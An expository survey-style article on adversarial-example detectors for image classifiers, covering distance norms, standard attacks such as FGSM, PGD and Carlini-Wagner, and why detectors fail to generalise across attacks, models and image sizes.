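# Adversarial-example detectors: the limits set by image size, attack and model

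## What does it mean for a detector to be independent of attack, model and image size?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, gives it the wrong label. The classifiers here are neural networks that label images, and the changes are usually too faint for a person to notice. One response is to make the network harder to fool. Another is to run a detector alongside it, a test that accepts an image as ordinary or rejects it as adversarial. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), researchers turned to detection because most defences that tried to make networks label adversarial images correctly had not worked.

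Researchers have mostly built and tested these detectors under narrow conditions. In *Adversarial examples detection through the sensitivity in space mappings*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2020) wrote that existing detectors often worked only for a given attack algorithm and that most defences did well only on small images. They wanted their own detector to work across different learning models as well.

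Researchers use "attack-agnostic" and "model-agnostic" for several different claims, some much weaker than others, so "independent of attack, model and image size" covers more than three properties. Distinguishing these claims requires a few terms.

### Measuring a small change

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a definition that fits nearly all of this work. If a classifier correctly labels an image x as class c, another image z is adversarial for x when the classifier gives z a different label, the distance between x and z is at most the perturbation budget ε, and z is still a valid image, with every value inside the permitted range. An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, which is harder to achieve.

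Distance can mean several things, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three measures in common use. L0 counts the pixels that differ (a colour pixel counts once, even if all three of its colour values change). L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Here is a patch of nine grey pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 255, and two ways of altering it:

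| | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patch | 120, 122, 125 | 118, 121, 124 | 117, 119, 123 | – | – | – |
| Every pixel moves by 2 | 122, 120, 127 | 116, 123, 122 | 119, 121, 121 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Only the centre moves, by 6 | 120, 122, 125 | 118, 127, 124 | 117, 119, 123 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The two altered patches are equally far from the original in L2 distance, but only the first is within an L∞ budget of 2, and only the second is within an L0 budget of one pixel. Whether a change counts as small therefore depends on the norm, and a detector that picks up faint noise spread over the whole image may miss one conspicuous pixel. (Papers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 2 levels appears as 2/255, or about 0.008.) Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three norms closely matches human perception. Researchers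 use them because they are easy to compute and earlier papers used them.

### The attacks

Five attacks recur in the detection literature. They differ in strength and also in the traces they leave, which matters more for a detector.

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each input value, the direction that makes the correct label less likely. Every value then takes one step of size ε in that direction:

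x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

This one step, with ε at 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, made a network trained on handwritten digits mislabel 89.4% of the altered images. FGSM is designed for speed and doesn't look for the smallest change that would work, so its trace is crude. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out that the method applies the same strength at every input value.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts from a random point within the budget and takes many small FGSM-style steps, pulling the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This proved too optimistic in practice.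 Croce and Hein traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to a loss function whose gradient vanishes when the classifier is very confident. PGD is still the usual yardstick, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack. It has the same limit as FGSM on how much each pixel value can change, but its changes are less uniform within that limit.

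DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for a small change that moves an image out of its correct class. It treats the class boundaries near the image as flat, steps to the closest one, and repeats until the label changes. In their review, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) report that DeepFool's perturbations are smaller than FGSM's at the same success rate. Because the algorithm stops as soon as the label changes, the image ends up just across the boundary. The pixels show little sign of the attack, but the classifier's confidence in the new label may be low.

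The Carlini-Wagner attack, which has versions for the L0, L2 and L∞ norms, minimises the size of the change plus a penalty. The L2 version minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ falls as the score of the attacker's chosen class pulls ahead of its nearest rival and stops falling once the lead reaches κ. At κ = 0 the image barely counts as the wrong class, while a higher κ makes the classifier confidently wrong but requires a larger change. The attacker can therefore choose whether to leave a narrow lead or a larger change for a detector to find. On one network for ordinary photographs, the attack succeeded by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

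Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that work in different ways, so it has no single signature for a detector to find. Two are self-adjusting versions of PGD. The third, FAB, searches for minimal perturbations, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random square-shaped changes. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and cut the accuracy of 13 by more than 10%. They offer it as a minimum test for a new defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, adopted it, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counts more than 120 defences there.

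### What counts as a large image

MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 input values. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. Each is 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 input values. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers usually crop to 224 × 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 150,528 input values, 49 times as many as CIFAR-10 and 192 times as many as MNIST.

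Carlini and Wagner call ImageNet a "large-image" task, and this usage is common. But a 12-megapixel photograph has about 240 times as many pixels as the standard ImageNet crop. When a detection paper reports success on large images, the images are nearly always about 224 pixels a side. Even results at that size are uncommon. Of the 34 detectors that Aldahdooh and colleagues tabulate, only about a third have a reported result on ImageNet.

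A detector is independent of image size if it still works on images with many more pixels than the ones it was developed on. Detectors may not have this property automatically. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear classifier with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. If every input moves by ε in the worst direction, the output shifts by εmn. The effect grows with the number of pixels even though the change to each pixel stays the same, so an attacker may get the same result on a larger image with a fainter perturbation.

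Moving a test from images of digits to ImageNet changes the image size, but it also replaces digits with photographs, raises the number of classes from ten to a thousand, and usually involves a different network. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) kept the number of classes constant by using CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Without some such control, a detector's failure on ImageNet may have nothing to do with image size.

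### What detectors read

A detector needs some quantity that differs between clean and adversarial inputs. The choice of quantity largely determines which kinds of independence are possible.

Some detectors look at raw pixels. Liu et al. (2019), in *Detection Based Defense Against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, use methods from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images. They compute hand-designed statistics of an image, weighted by an estimate of where an attack is likely to have modified it, and pass them to a simple statistical classifier. This classifier doesn't need access to the internals of the protected network.

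Other detectors use internal features, the numbers a network's layers produce before it outputs a label. Metzen and colleagues attach a small network to one layer of the classifier and train it to output the probability that the input is adversarial. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* uses summary statistics of the convolutional layers. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Features Distance Spaces* tracks the features from the first layer to the last, on the argument that adversarial inputs take a different path through the network.

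Another family of detectors measures how stable the prediction is. *Feature Squeezing* reduces an image's colour depth or smooths it, runs the classifier on the original and the altered version, and rejects the image if the two predictions differ by more than a threshold. The idea is that an adversarial label depends on fine detail that squeezing destroys. Some detectors instead switch off random units in the network and check whether the label changes.

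Finally, some tests compare batches of inputs. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) measures the distance between two sets of inputs, then repeatedly shuffles the inputs between the sets and measures again. If the shuffled sets are seldom as far apart as the originals, the originals probably came from different distributions. Such a test can show that a batch contains something unusual, but it does not identify which images are adversarial, so it is better suited to auditing batches than to screening individual images.

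Detectors of all these kinds also differ in their training data. Aldahdooh and colleagues call a detector supervised if its designers use adversarial examples to build it and unsupervised if they use only clean data.

### Scores and attackers

The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags. Neither rate means much without the other. Carlini and Wagner tested two early detectors on CIFAR-10, a dataset the detectors' designers had made no claims about, and found that flagging 70% of the adversarial images meant rejecting 40% of the clean ones. The true-positive rate also depends on which adversarial examples are counted. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only those that fool the classifier, so a paper that also counts failed attempts will report a different rate for the same detector.

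Most detectors produce a score, and the designer picks a threshold above which an input is flagged as adversarial. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images. ROC-AUC summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, so random guessing gets 50% and perfect separation gets 100%. ROC-AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it slightly overstates their practical performance, because a deployed detector works at one threshold and usually needs a very low false-positive rate there. An AUC of 95% does not determine how many attacks the detector catches at that threshold.

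The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the attack. Carlini and Wagner, following earlier work, describe three cases:

- A zero-knowledge attacker targets the classifier and does not know that a detector exists.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its designer trained it, but does not have the trained detector or the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute, attack that, and rely on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another.
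- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters too, and tries to deceive it and the classifier together. The usual term today is adaptive attacker.

Metzen and colleagues describe a simple version of the last case. Instead of increasing the classifier's loss alone, the attacker uses gradient ascent to increase a weighted sum of (1 − σ) times the classifier's loss and σ times the detector's loss.

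The term "white-box" causes confusion here because it ordinarily means that the attacker knows everything about the classifier, but the attacker may not know that a detector exists. *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022) uses the term in this way. Even a strong attack such as AutoAttack is zero-knowledge in its standard form, because it optimises only against the classifier. Most of the high scores in this literature come from zero-knowledge tests, which Carlini and Wagner consider so weak that any detector should pass them easily.

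### Degrees of attack independence

A detector is attack-independent if it works on attacks, settings and perturbation types that were not used to build or tune it. This requirement can be more or less strict.

The weakest claim is that the detector works on new settings of a known attack, such as PGD with a smaller ε or Carlini-Wagner with a higher κ. Even this is not trivial, because a smaller ε leaves a fainter trace.

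A more ambitious claim is that a detector can catch a new attack algorithm working under the same norm. Metzen and colleagues trained each detector on one attack and reported that the detectors generalised to "similar and weaker adversaries". This careful wording leaves out dissimilar and stronger adversaries, which defenders have most reason to fear.

An attack may also use a new kind of perturbation. A detector built on faint noise under an L∞ budget might have to detect an attack that changes a few pixels, or one that rotates and shifts the whole image. A rotation can change nearly every pixel by a large amount and still look harmless to a person, so none of the three norms captures it well.

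The last case, the adaptive attacker, differs in kind from the others. A designer can hold out a known attack from training and test the detector on it later, but can't do this with an attack that somebody will write after reading the paper describing the detector. Carlini and Wagner wrote such attacks and defeated all ten of the detectors they examined.

Each of these degrees of independence needs its own test, because a detector that meets one may not meet another, even a weaker one. For example, a detector can handle an unfamiliar attack algorithm with a large perturbation budget and still miss a familiar one with a small budget.

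A detector built without any attacks is not guaranteed to work against all of them. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (Cheng, Hussein and colleagues, 2022) treats detection as a search for anomalies, measuring how far an input departs from the statistics of clean images and how sharply the classifier's loss curves around it. The paper reports an overall ROC-AUC of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and 89.7% on the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and performance comparable to detectors trained on adversarial examples for "most of the attacks". The method is "agnostic" in the sense that it was built without attacks. Whether its performance is also independent of the attack has to be tested, and the comparable results on only "most" attacks suggest that it is not entirely so.

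### Three senses of model independence

"Model-agnostic" is used even more loosely. In one sense, it means that the detector needs no access to the classifier's internals. The pixel detectors meet this condition by design, as does the batch test in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. The paper claims model-agnostic detection for this reason and argues that rival methods apply only to the classifier studied because they rely on its internal activations. Prediction-stability detectors fall in between, since many need the classifier's outputs but not its internals.

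A detector can also be model-independent in the sense that it catches adversarial examples made against other models. This matters because attackers often work on a substitute network and rely on the examples transferring to the target. On CIFAR-100, *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* trains its detector on adversarial examples made with one network and tests it on examples made with a network of a different architecture. The AUC stays high across the combinations. The paper leaves FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, out of the results because its approach is known to miss FAB attacks. So a detector can work almost equally well whichever network the attacker used and still miss a particular attack algorithm.

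In the remaining sense, an independent detector keeps working when its owner replaces the protected classifier. Companies often retrain and replace models, so this sense may matter most in practice. The side network of Metzen and colleagues is not independent in this sense as it stands, because it takes the feature maps of one particular trained classifier as input. A new classifier produces different features, and perhaps a different number of them.

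A detector can have one of these properties without the others. A detector that reads only pixels still runs after the classifier is replaced, because it does not use the classifier's internals. But it may have learned the noise patterns that attacks on one architecture produce, and attacks on the new classifier may produce different ones. To remain useful, it must catch examples made against a model that was not part of its training. A detector that reads a classifier's internal features may well flag examples made against another network, provided that they disturb those features, and still be useless once its own classifier is replaced.

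### Portable methods and portable detectors

Much of the disagreement over whether a detector is general arises because "the detector works on several models" can mean two things. Researchers may have refitted the detector to each model, which is evidence that the method transfers between models. Or they may have fitted it once and used it unchanged on the other models, which is evidence that the detector itself transfers.

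Metzen and colleagues' method is portable. They applied it to both CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, though they note that the details of the side network, and of how it attaches, are specific to the dataset and the classifier. For CIFAR-10, they took a trained classifier, generated an adversarial counterpart for each of 45,000 training images, and trained the side network on the pairs. Anyone who replaces the classifier has to repeat this work, with full access to the new one. Refitting a method like feature squeezing may only require choosing a new threshold on clean images, which takes little work, but the threshold is still fitted to one model and may not suit another.

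Independence from attack and from image size is ambiguous in the same way. If a method yields a good PGD detector when trained on PGD and a good DeepFool detector when trained on DeepFool, it is portable across attacks, but it offers no protection against a new attack until someone has samples of it. Similarly, successfully retraining a side network on 224-pixel images shows that the method scales, but not how the version trained at 32 pixels would have performed on the larger images. A portable method is valuable, and may be enough for an engineer with time and full access to the model. However, the word "agnostic" suggests a stronger claim, and results tables often don't make clear which of the two they report.

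## Why do detectors that work on small images fail on larger ones?

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten published detectors, several of them on both MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They usually began with a zero-knowledge attacker, who doesn't know a detector is in use, and generated the adversarial examples with their own L2 attack. Some detectors that worked well on the digits were useless on the photographs. A CIFAR-10 image is only four pixels wider than an MNIST image, so the number of pixels can hardly be the whole explanation.

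### From digits to small photographs

The most instructive failure is a test by Hendrycks and Gimpel based on principal component analysis. This technique describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, ordered from most to least by how much of the variation among the training images they account for. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are 784 patterns. The last patterns are almost absent from clean digits but noticeably present in adversarial ones, so the test can detect the attack on MNIST.

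Carlini and Wagner reproduced the result and traced it to the blank margins of MNIST images. Each image is a smaller picture of a digit centred in a 28 × 28 frame, so the pixels near the edge are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 patterns consist mostly of those border pixels and together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. An ordinary attack changes pixels everywhere, including the margin, and the test detects the changes there. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank margin, and on them the test found no difference between clean and adversarial images.

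Feinman and colleagues' detector applies kernel density estimation to the classifier's last hidden layer instead of the pixels. If the classifier labels an image "cat", the detector compares the image's internal features with those of the training images of cats, and flags the image if too few of them are close. This detected the attack on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images scored as more likely than the originals they came from. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the method amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier on a network's features, and that similar classifiers were already known to resist attacks on MNIST. The network's designer chooses the size of the hidden layer, so the extra pixels of CIFAR-10 don't directly make the density harder to estimate.

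Two detectors that learn from adversarial examples, one by Grosse and colleagues and one by Gong and colleagues, caught about 98% of the attacks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they had to reject 40% of clean images to catch 70% of the adversarial ones. Grosse and colleagues' batch test failed to tell 100 adversarial MNIST digits from 100 clean ones, and on CIFAR-10 it still failed with 10,000 images in each set.

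Feinman and colleagues' second method caught a higher share of attacks on CIFAR-10 (95%) than on MNIST (75%), which has smaller and simpler images. The method switches off random units in the classifier and flags an image if the outputs vary too much over about 30 runs. Carlini and Wagner give no false-positive rates with these two figures, so the figures are hard to compare with those for other detectors. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that larger or more complicated images are bad for detectors in general.

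Perturbation size may explain the pattern. Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples lay at an average L2 distance from the originals of 2.05 on an unprotected MNIST network and 0.169 on an unprotected CIFAR-10 network. Spread evenly over all the input values, these distances amount to a change of about 19 brightness levels per value on MNIST and less than one on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classifier is much easier to fool, so the attacker changes the image much less, and a detector that looks for disturbance has less to find. A detector that looks for an unstable label may not suffer in the same way, because a small change that carries an image just over a class boundary leaves the label as unstable as a large change that stops at the same place.

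### The same detectors on ImageNet

Li and colleagues also re-ran two published detectors on ImageNet. MagNet, which is trained only on clean images, had a false-positive rate of 17%. The detector of Gong and colleagues had a false-positive rate of 100%.

These errors occur on clean images, so the strength of the attack does not directly explain them. The cause must be something about the clean images themselves or about how the detector was fitted to them.

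MagNet may fail on larger images because its autoencoders lose fine detail. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a shorter internal description and then rebuilds the image from it. One trained only on ordinary images should rebuild those well and strange ones badly, so a large gap between an image and its reconstruction is a sign of tampering. A short description captures nearly all of a handwritten digit, which is a few strokes on a blank background, but it loses much of the texture in a photograph of fur or gravel. The autoencoder blurs that texture, so even a clean photograph ends up with a large gap.

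The gap also varies a great deal between photographs. Suppose that the reconstruction of a plain sky misses by about 3 brightness levels per value, and the reconstruction of a dog's coat by about 10. The mean squared errors are then 9 and 100. An attack that moves every value by 2 levels adds about 4, if the autoencoder removes all of it, so the attacked sky has an error of 13. Any threshold that lets the clean dog through will let the attacked sky through as well, and a threshold of 12 would catch the sky but reject every dog. A larger autoencoder would reproduce the coat more faithfully, but it might then reproduce the attack as well. (The numbers are invented, but the attack really can be this small compared with the texture of a photograph.)

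Models that estimate how common an image is have a related difficulty, because they need training images that resemble it. If pixels varied independently, the squared distance between two random images would be a sum of n terms, one per pixel, with an average proportional to n and a spread proportional only to √n. As n grew, the distances would become nearly equal relative to their average, and an image's nearest neighbour would be hardly nearer than any other image. Real pixels are strongly correlated, which makes the problem milder. Using a network's features instead of pixels reduces it further, but kernel density estimation on such features still failed on CIFAR-10.

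The 100% figure needs a different explanation. Gong and colleagues' detector is a separate network that learns to sort images into clean and adversarial. If such a network learns no usable difference between the two, it may give every image the same answer. That very likely happened here, since the detector flagged every clean image. If so, the result shows that training failed, but it doesn't measure how different the two kinds of image are. Re-runs of other people's detectors also deserve some caution in general. Li and colleagues were proposing their own detector, and may not have tuned a rival as patiently as its designers would. Carlini and Wagner, who weren't proposing one, found the side network of Metzen and colleagues very difficult to train even on CIFAR-10, and tried several optimisers and settings before reporting the best version they could get.

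### What extra pixels give the attacker

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier also gives a general reason why large images might favour the attacker. The classifier multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the results. To compare image sizes fairly, we can give every weight the same magnitude and fix the length of the weight vector at 1, which makes each weight either +1/√n or −1/√n.

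An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε raises each value that has a positive weight and lowers each value that has a negative one. Every change pushes the score in the same direction by ε/√n, and there are n of them:

worst-case shift = n · ε/√n = ε√n

If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel out, and the typical size of the sum (its standard deviation) is √n · ε/√n = ε. An attacker's noise is therefore √n times as effective as random noise of the same strength.

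| | Input values (n) | Worst-case shift | Random shift | Change per value that shifts the score by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28ε | ε | 9.1 brightness levels |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55ε | ε | 4.6 brightness levels |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388ε | ε | 0.66 brightness levels |

The last column assumes that the attacker must move the score by the same amount in all three cases. On ImageNet the necessary change is less than one brightness level, but an ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so the attacker would change about two thirds of the values by one level and leave the rest unchanged.

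Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 estimate grew with the number of inputs, n, rather than with √n, because they held the average weight constant. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) correct this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Engineers normally start a network with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to n, so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. Typical weights therefore shrink as 1/√n. A classifier's average sensitivity to a single input value would have to shrink much faster, as 1/n, for its vulnerability to stay constant as images grow.

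Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the result from one layer to nearly all the feedforward architectures in use at the time. A small L∞ attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and they prove that this sum grows as √n in freshly initialised networks. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, but in their experiments the growth persisted after both ordinary training and training on PGD examples. It weakened as they penalised large gradients more heavily, and eventually disappeared.

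The √n effect is real, but it comes at least partly from how people train networks. Removing it means giving up some test accuracy, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the last few points require considerably larger gradients. They found larger gradients on test images than on training images as well, which suggests that a penalty applied during training protects new images less than training images.

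This argument also can't account for most of the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Because √n is only about twice as large for CIFAR-10, an attacker should need about half the change per value, but in Carlini and Wagner's figures the change is about 24 times smaller. The rest must come from the photographs being harder to classify than the digits, or from the different network.

### What extra pixels give the detector

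A detector gets the extra pixels too. Imagine one that filters out the visible content of an image and measures the average squared size of the noise that remains. Call that average v for a clean image. If the n noise values are independent and roughly bell-shaped, chance alone moves the average by about v√(2/n). An attack that adds +ε or −ε to every value, without regard to the noise already there, raises the average by ε². The attack therefore stands out from chance by a factor of

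ε² / (v√(2/n)) = (ε²/v) · √(n/2)

n is 49 times larger for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. If ε stays the same, the attack stands out seven times as clearly on the larger images. But against a linear classifier, the attacker can now shift the score by the same amount with a seventh of the ε. This reduces ε² by a factor of 49, so the attack stands out only a seventh as clearly as it did on the small images. An experiment that moves to larger images but keeps ε fixed therefore makes the detector look better than it would against an attacker who reduces ε.

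The calculation treats v as known, but v differs from one photograph to the next, as in the example of the sky and the dog. Using photographs with more pixels does not reduce this variation.

Liu et al. say that their steganalysis detector can't do very well on MNIST or CIFAR-10 because the images are too small, although they give no figures for either. Their reason makes sense given how many numbers the detector computes from each image. The simpler version takes the differences between neighbouring pixels and records how often each difference follows each possible pair of preceding ones. It considers differences from −3 to 3, which gives seven values and 7³ = 343 combinations. It keeps one table for the horizontal and vertical directions and another for the diagonals, which makes 686 numbers in all.

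Each entry in the tables needs a run of four adjacent pixels. An MNIST image contains 700 horizontal runs of four, or about two for each combination. A frequency estimated from two cases has a relative error of roughly 70%. A 224 × 224 image contains 49,504 such runs in each colour channel, or about 144 per combination, which reduces the error to about 8%. The detector's more elaborate version computes 34,671 numbers per image, or 44 for every pixel of an MNIST digit.

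The method works well on ImageNet. Liu et al. attacked VGG-16, a standard network, with adversarial versions of 40,000 photographs, and tested each detector on the same attack it was trained on. The more elaborate version of the method, which gives more weight to the areas an attack was likely to have changed, correctly identified 93% of the Carlini-Wagner images and 92% of the clean ones. Against FGSM, limited to changing each pixel value by at most 2 brightness levels, it correctly identified about 98% of both the adversarial and the clean images.

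Fainter changes are harder to detect, and the version without the weighting shows this more clearly. It recognised 94% of the FGSM images at the same budget, but only 68% of the Carlini-Wagner images, where guessing would get 50%. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, which can be very small on a large image.

These results also qualify one of Carlini and Wagner's conclusions. They judged that detectors which operate directly on pixel values are too simple to succeed, and noted that on CIFAR-10 even weak attacks often got past them. They had tested such detectors only on images of 28 and 32 pixels a side, where there is very little pixel evidence to collect. (Liu et al. didn't test an attacker who targets their detector, so the other half of Carlini and Wagner's case against pixel detectors is untouched.)

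*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) states the same trade-off as a theorem. Its detector compares an image's neighbours in the classifier's feature space with its neighbours in a second space, where every pixel value is rounded up or down to an adjacent prime number according to a secret key. An attack should move the image a long way in the first space and much less in the second, and the detector looks for this mismatch. In the paper's bounds, the term for how far an attack can spread out an image's neighbourhood is proportional to √n times the largest change to any pixel. The term grows with the image if the pixel change is fixed, but stays constant if the attacker reduces the change in proportion to 1/√n.

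That term is part of an upper bound, so on its own it does not guarantee that an attack will spread the neighbourhood at all. Kaul and colleagues also prove that the probability of two different images rounding to the same result falls exponentially with the number of pixels. They assume that pixels vary independently, which is not true of photographs. Their measured results are better evidence than the theorems, with detection scores of about 0.98 to 0.99 on ImageNet.

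### Is size itself the cause?

The linear argument leaves out the score of the clean image. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that this score is also a sum over n values, so it too grows with image size, and a small fixed ε may not be enough to overturn it. Whether this protects the classifier depends on what the extra pixels contain. If every pixel favours the correct class by an amount a, the clean score is a√n, and the attacker needs an ε of a at every image size. If the extra pixels favour the right and wrong classes about equally, the clean score hardly grows, and the ε needed shrinks as the image gets larger. The paper concludes that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples at all, which seems to me too strong a claim to rest on the first case alone.

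Enlarging a digit is an example of the first case. If every pixel becomes a block of k × k identical pixels, and the classifier spreads each old weight evenly over the new block while keeping the weight vector at length 1, the clean score and the worst-case shift both grow by a factor of k. The image has k² times as many pixels but is exactly as hard to attack under the same L∞ budget. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) use enlarged MNIST digits as an example of an image class with no fundamental link between dimension and robustness. They conclude that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data, not its dimension.

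The same reasoning applies when a system shrinks a 12-megapixel photograph to 224 × 224 by averaging blocks of pixels. If the attacker changes no pixel in the original by more than ε, no average changes by more than ε either, so the extra pixels give the attacker no more power over the classifier. But a detector that reads the original photograph can still examine every pixel.

Shafahi and colleagues are better known for theorems that seem to point the other way. The simplest concerns images that lie on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. If a classifier assigns a class no more than half of the sphere, then a random image from that class either gets the wrong label or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with a probability of at least

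1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Here V is the peak density of the class relative to an even spread over the sphere. The theorem holds whatever the shape of the classifier's boundaries, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any region that covers half of it. With 784 dimensions and an ε of 0.1, at least 98.7% of the sphere lies within ε of such a region. With 3,072 dimensions, all but about one part in seven million does.

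But the guarantee disappears if V is large enough. At 784 dimensions and the same ε, the bound drops to zero once the class is about 80 times as concentrated as an even spread. Real images are far more concentrated than that. MNIST is an extreme example, because its border pixels are almost always zero. A similar theorem covers images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, but its basic form guarantees nothing for an L∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice in experiments. Shafahi and colleagues note that a tighter version can give a guarantee if a class occupies a very small share of the space, as at least one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes must.

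Simon-Gabriel and colleagues think that theorems of this kind misidentify the cause of vulnerability. As resolution rises, neighbouring pixels become more correlated and the distribution of images becomes more sharply peaked, so the theorems' assumptions fit larger images less well. They argue that higher resolution should intuitively make classification easier, and that if networks become more vulnerable, the cause is in the networks. They disagree with Shafahi and colleagues about the cause, but under both explanations, a large number of pixels is not enough on its own to make a network vulnerable.

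*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies a toy problem in which a network has to tell two concentric spheres apart, and links the network's vulnerability to the small share of points it still misclassifies. Even if such results hold for real images, according to the paper, defence would still be possible but would require models that generalise better. Theorists have continued this work, for example in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), on convolutional networks with random weights.

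All of these results concern classifiers without a detector. A theorem may prove that the attacker can reach a misclassified point, but the detector might still reject that point. Nearly every image could lie close to a region that the detector rejects, and the attacker would gain nothing by moving there.

The number of classes may explain part of the failure that the number of pixels does not. In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) built a detector that reduces the activity of each unit in a classifier's late layers to a coarse code, such as on or off, and compares the resulting pattern with patterns from known clean and adversarial images. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, and found that more classes made it easier for the DeepFool attack to produce an adversarial example that the detector missed. They argue that many of the 1,000 classes are similar,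 so an attacker can change the classifier's label from one dog breed to another without producing unusual activity inside the network.

Switching from one dataset to the other changes the image size and the network as well as the classes. But Lu and colleagues also ran a variant on ImageNet alone, in which DeepFool had to push the image out of the classifier's original top five labels, so that a swap between closely related classes no longer counted as a success. The attack became much weaker. The photographs were the same size as before, so pixel count can't explain the difference, and the arrangement of the classes evidently has an effect of its own.

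Metzen and colleagues tested the opposite case, larger images with few classes, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They chose the classes at random, partly to avoid very similar ones that would make the attacker's task too easy. They trained their detector, a side network, on 10,000 images and did not tune its design for the new data. The results were roughly similar to those on CIFAR-10. This is modest evidence, because the test set had only 500 images and the attacks did not target the detector, but it shows that a newly trained detector can work at higher resolution when the number of classes stays at ten.

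The effects of image variety and network architecture are harder to isolate, because Carlini and Wagner used a much deeper network for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. Differences in the attack also complicate comparisons, as in their re-test of a detector designed on ImageNet. The detector examines the classifier's convolutional layers one after another and rejects an image if any stage flags it as adversarial. Its designers reported that on ImageNet the first stage caught 80% of adversarial images with no false alarms. In the re-test on small images, the full sequence of stages rejected 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images. These results don't establish that the detector works only on large images, because its designers used an older attack and Carlini and Wagner used their own.

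A cleaner experiment would shrink one set of photographs to several sizes and keep the classes and type of network the same. It would compare detectors both at a fixed ε and at the smallest ε that fools each classifier, since larger images can make detection easier under one of these conditions and harder under the other.

The computation required also makes it harder to test detectors on large images. Kaul and colleagues left one rival detector out of their ImageNet comparison because training its backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features, took too much computation at that scale. Detectors that need little fitting, such as feature squeezing, are easier to run on ImageNet. Some new work still uses small images. For example, GraphRectify, a detector from 2026, uses images of 32 × 32 pixels.

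## Why does a detector built for one attack miss others?

A supervised detector is trained on clean images and images altered by a particular attack at a particular strength. It can learn to use any difference between the two groups, even one unrelated to fooling the classifier. FGSM, for example, changes nearly every pixel value by the same amount, so a detector can learn to recognise that uniform noise and learn nothing about mislabelled images in general. An attack that fools the classifier in another way may leave no such noise.

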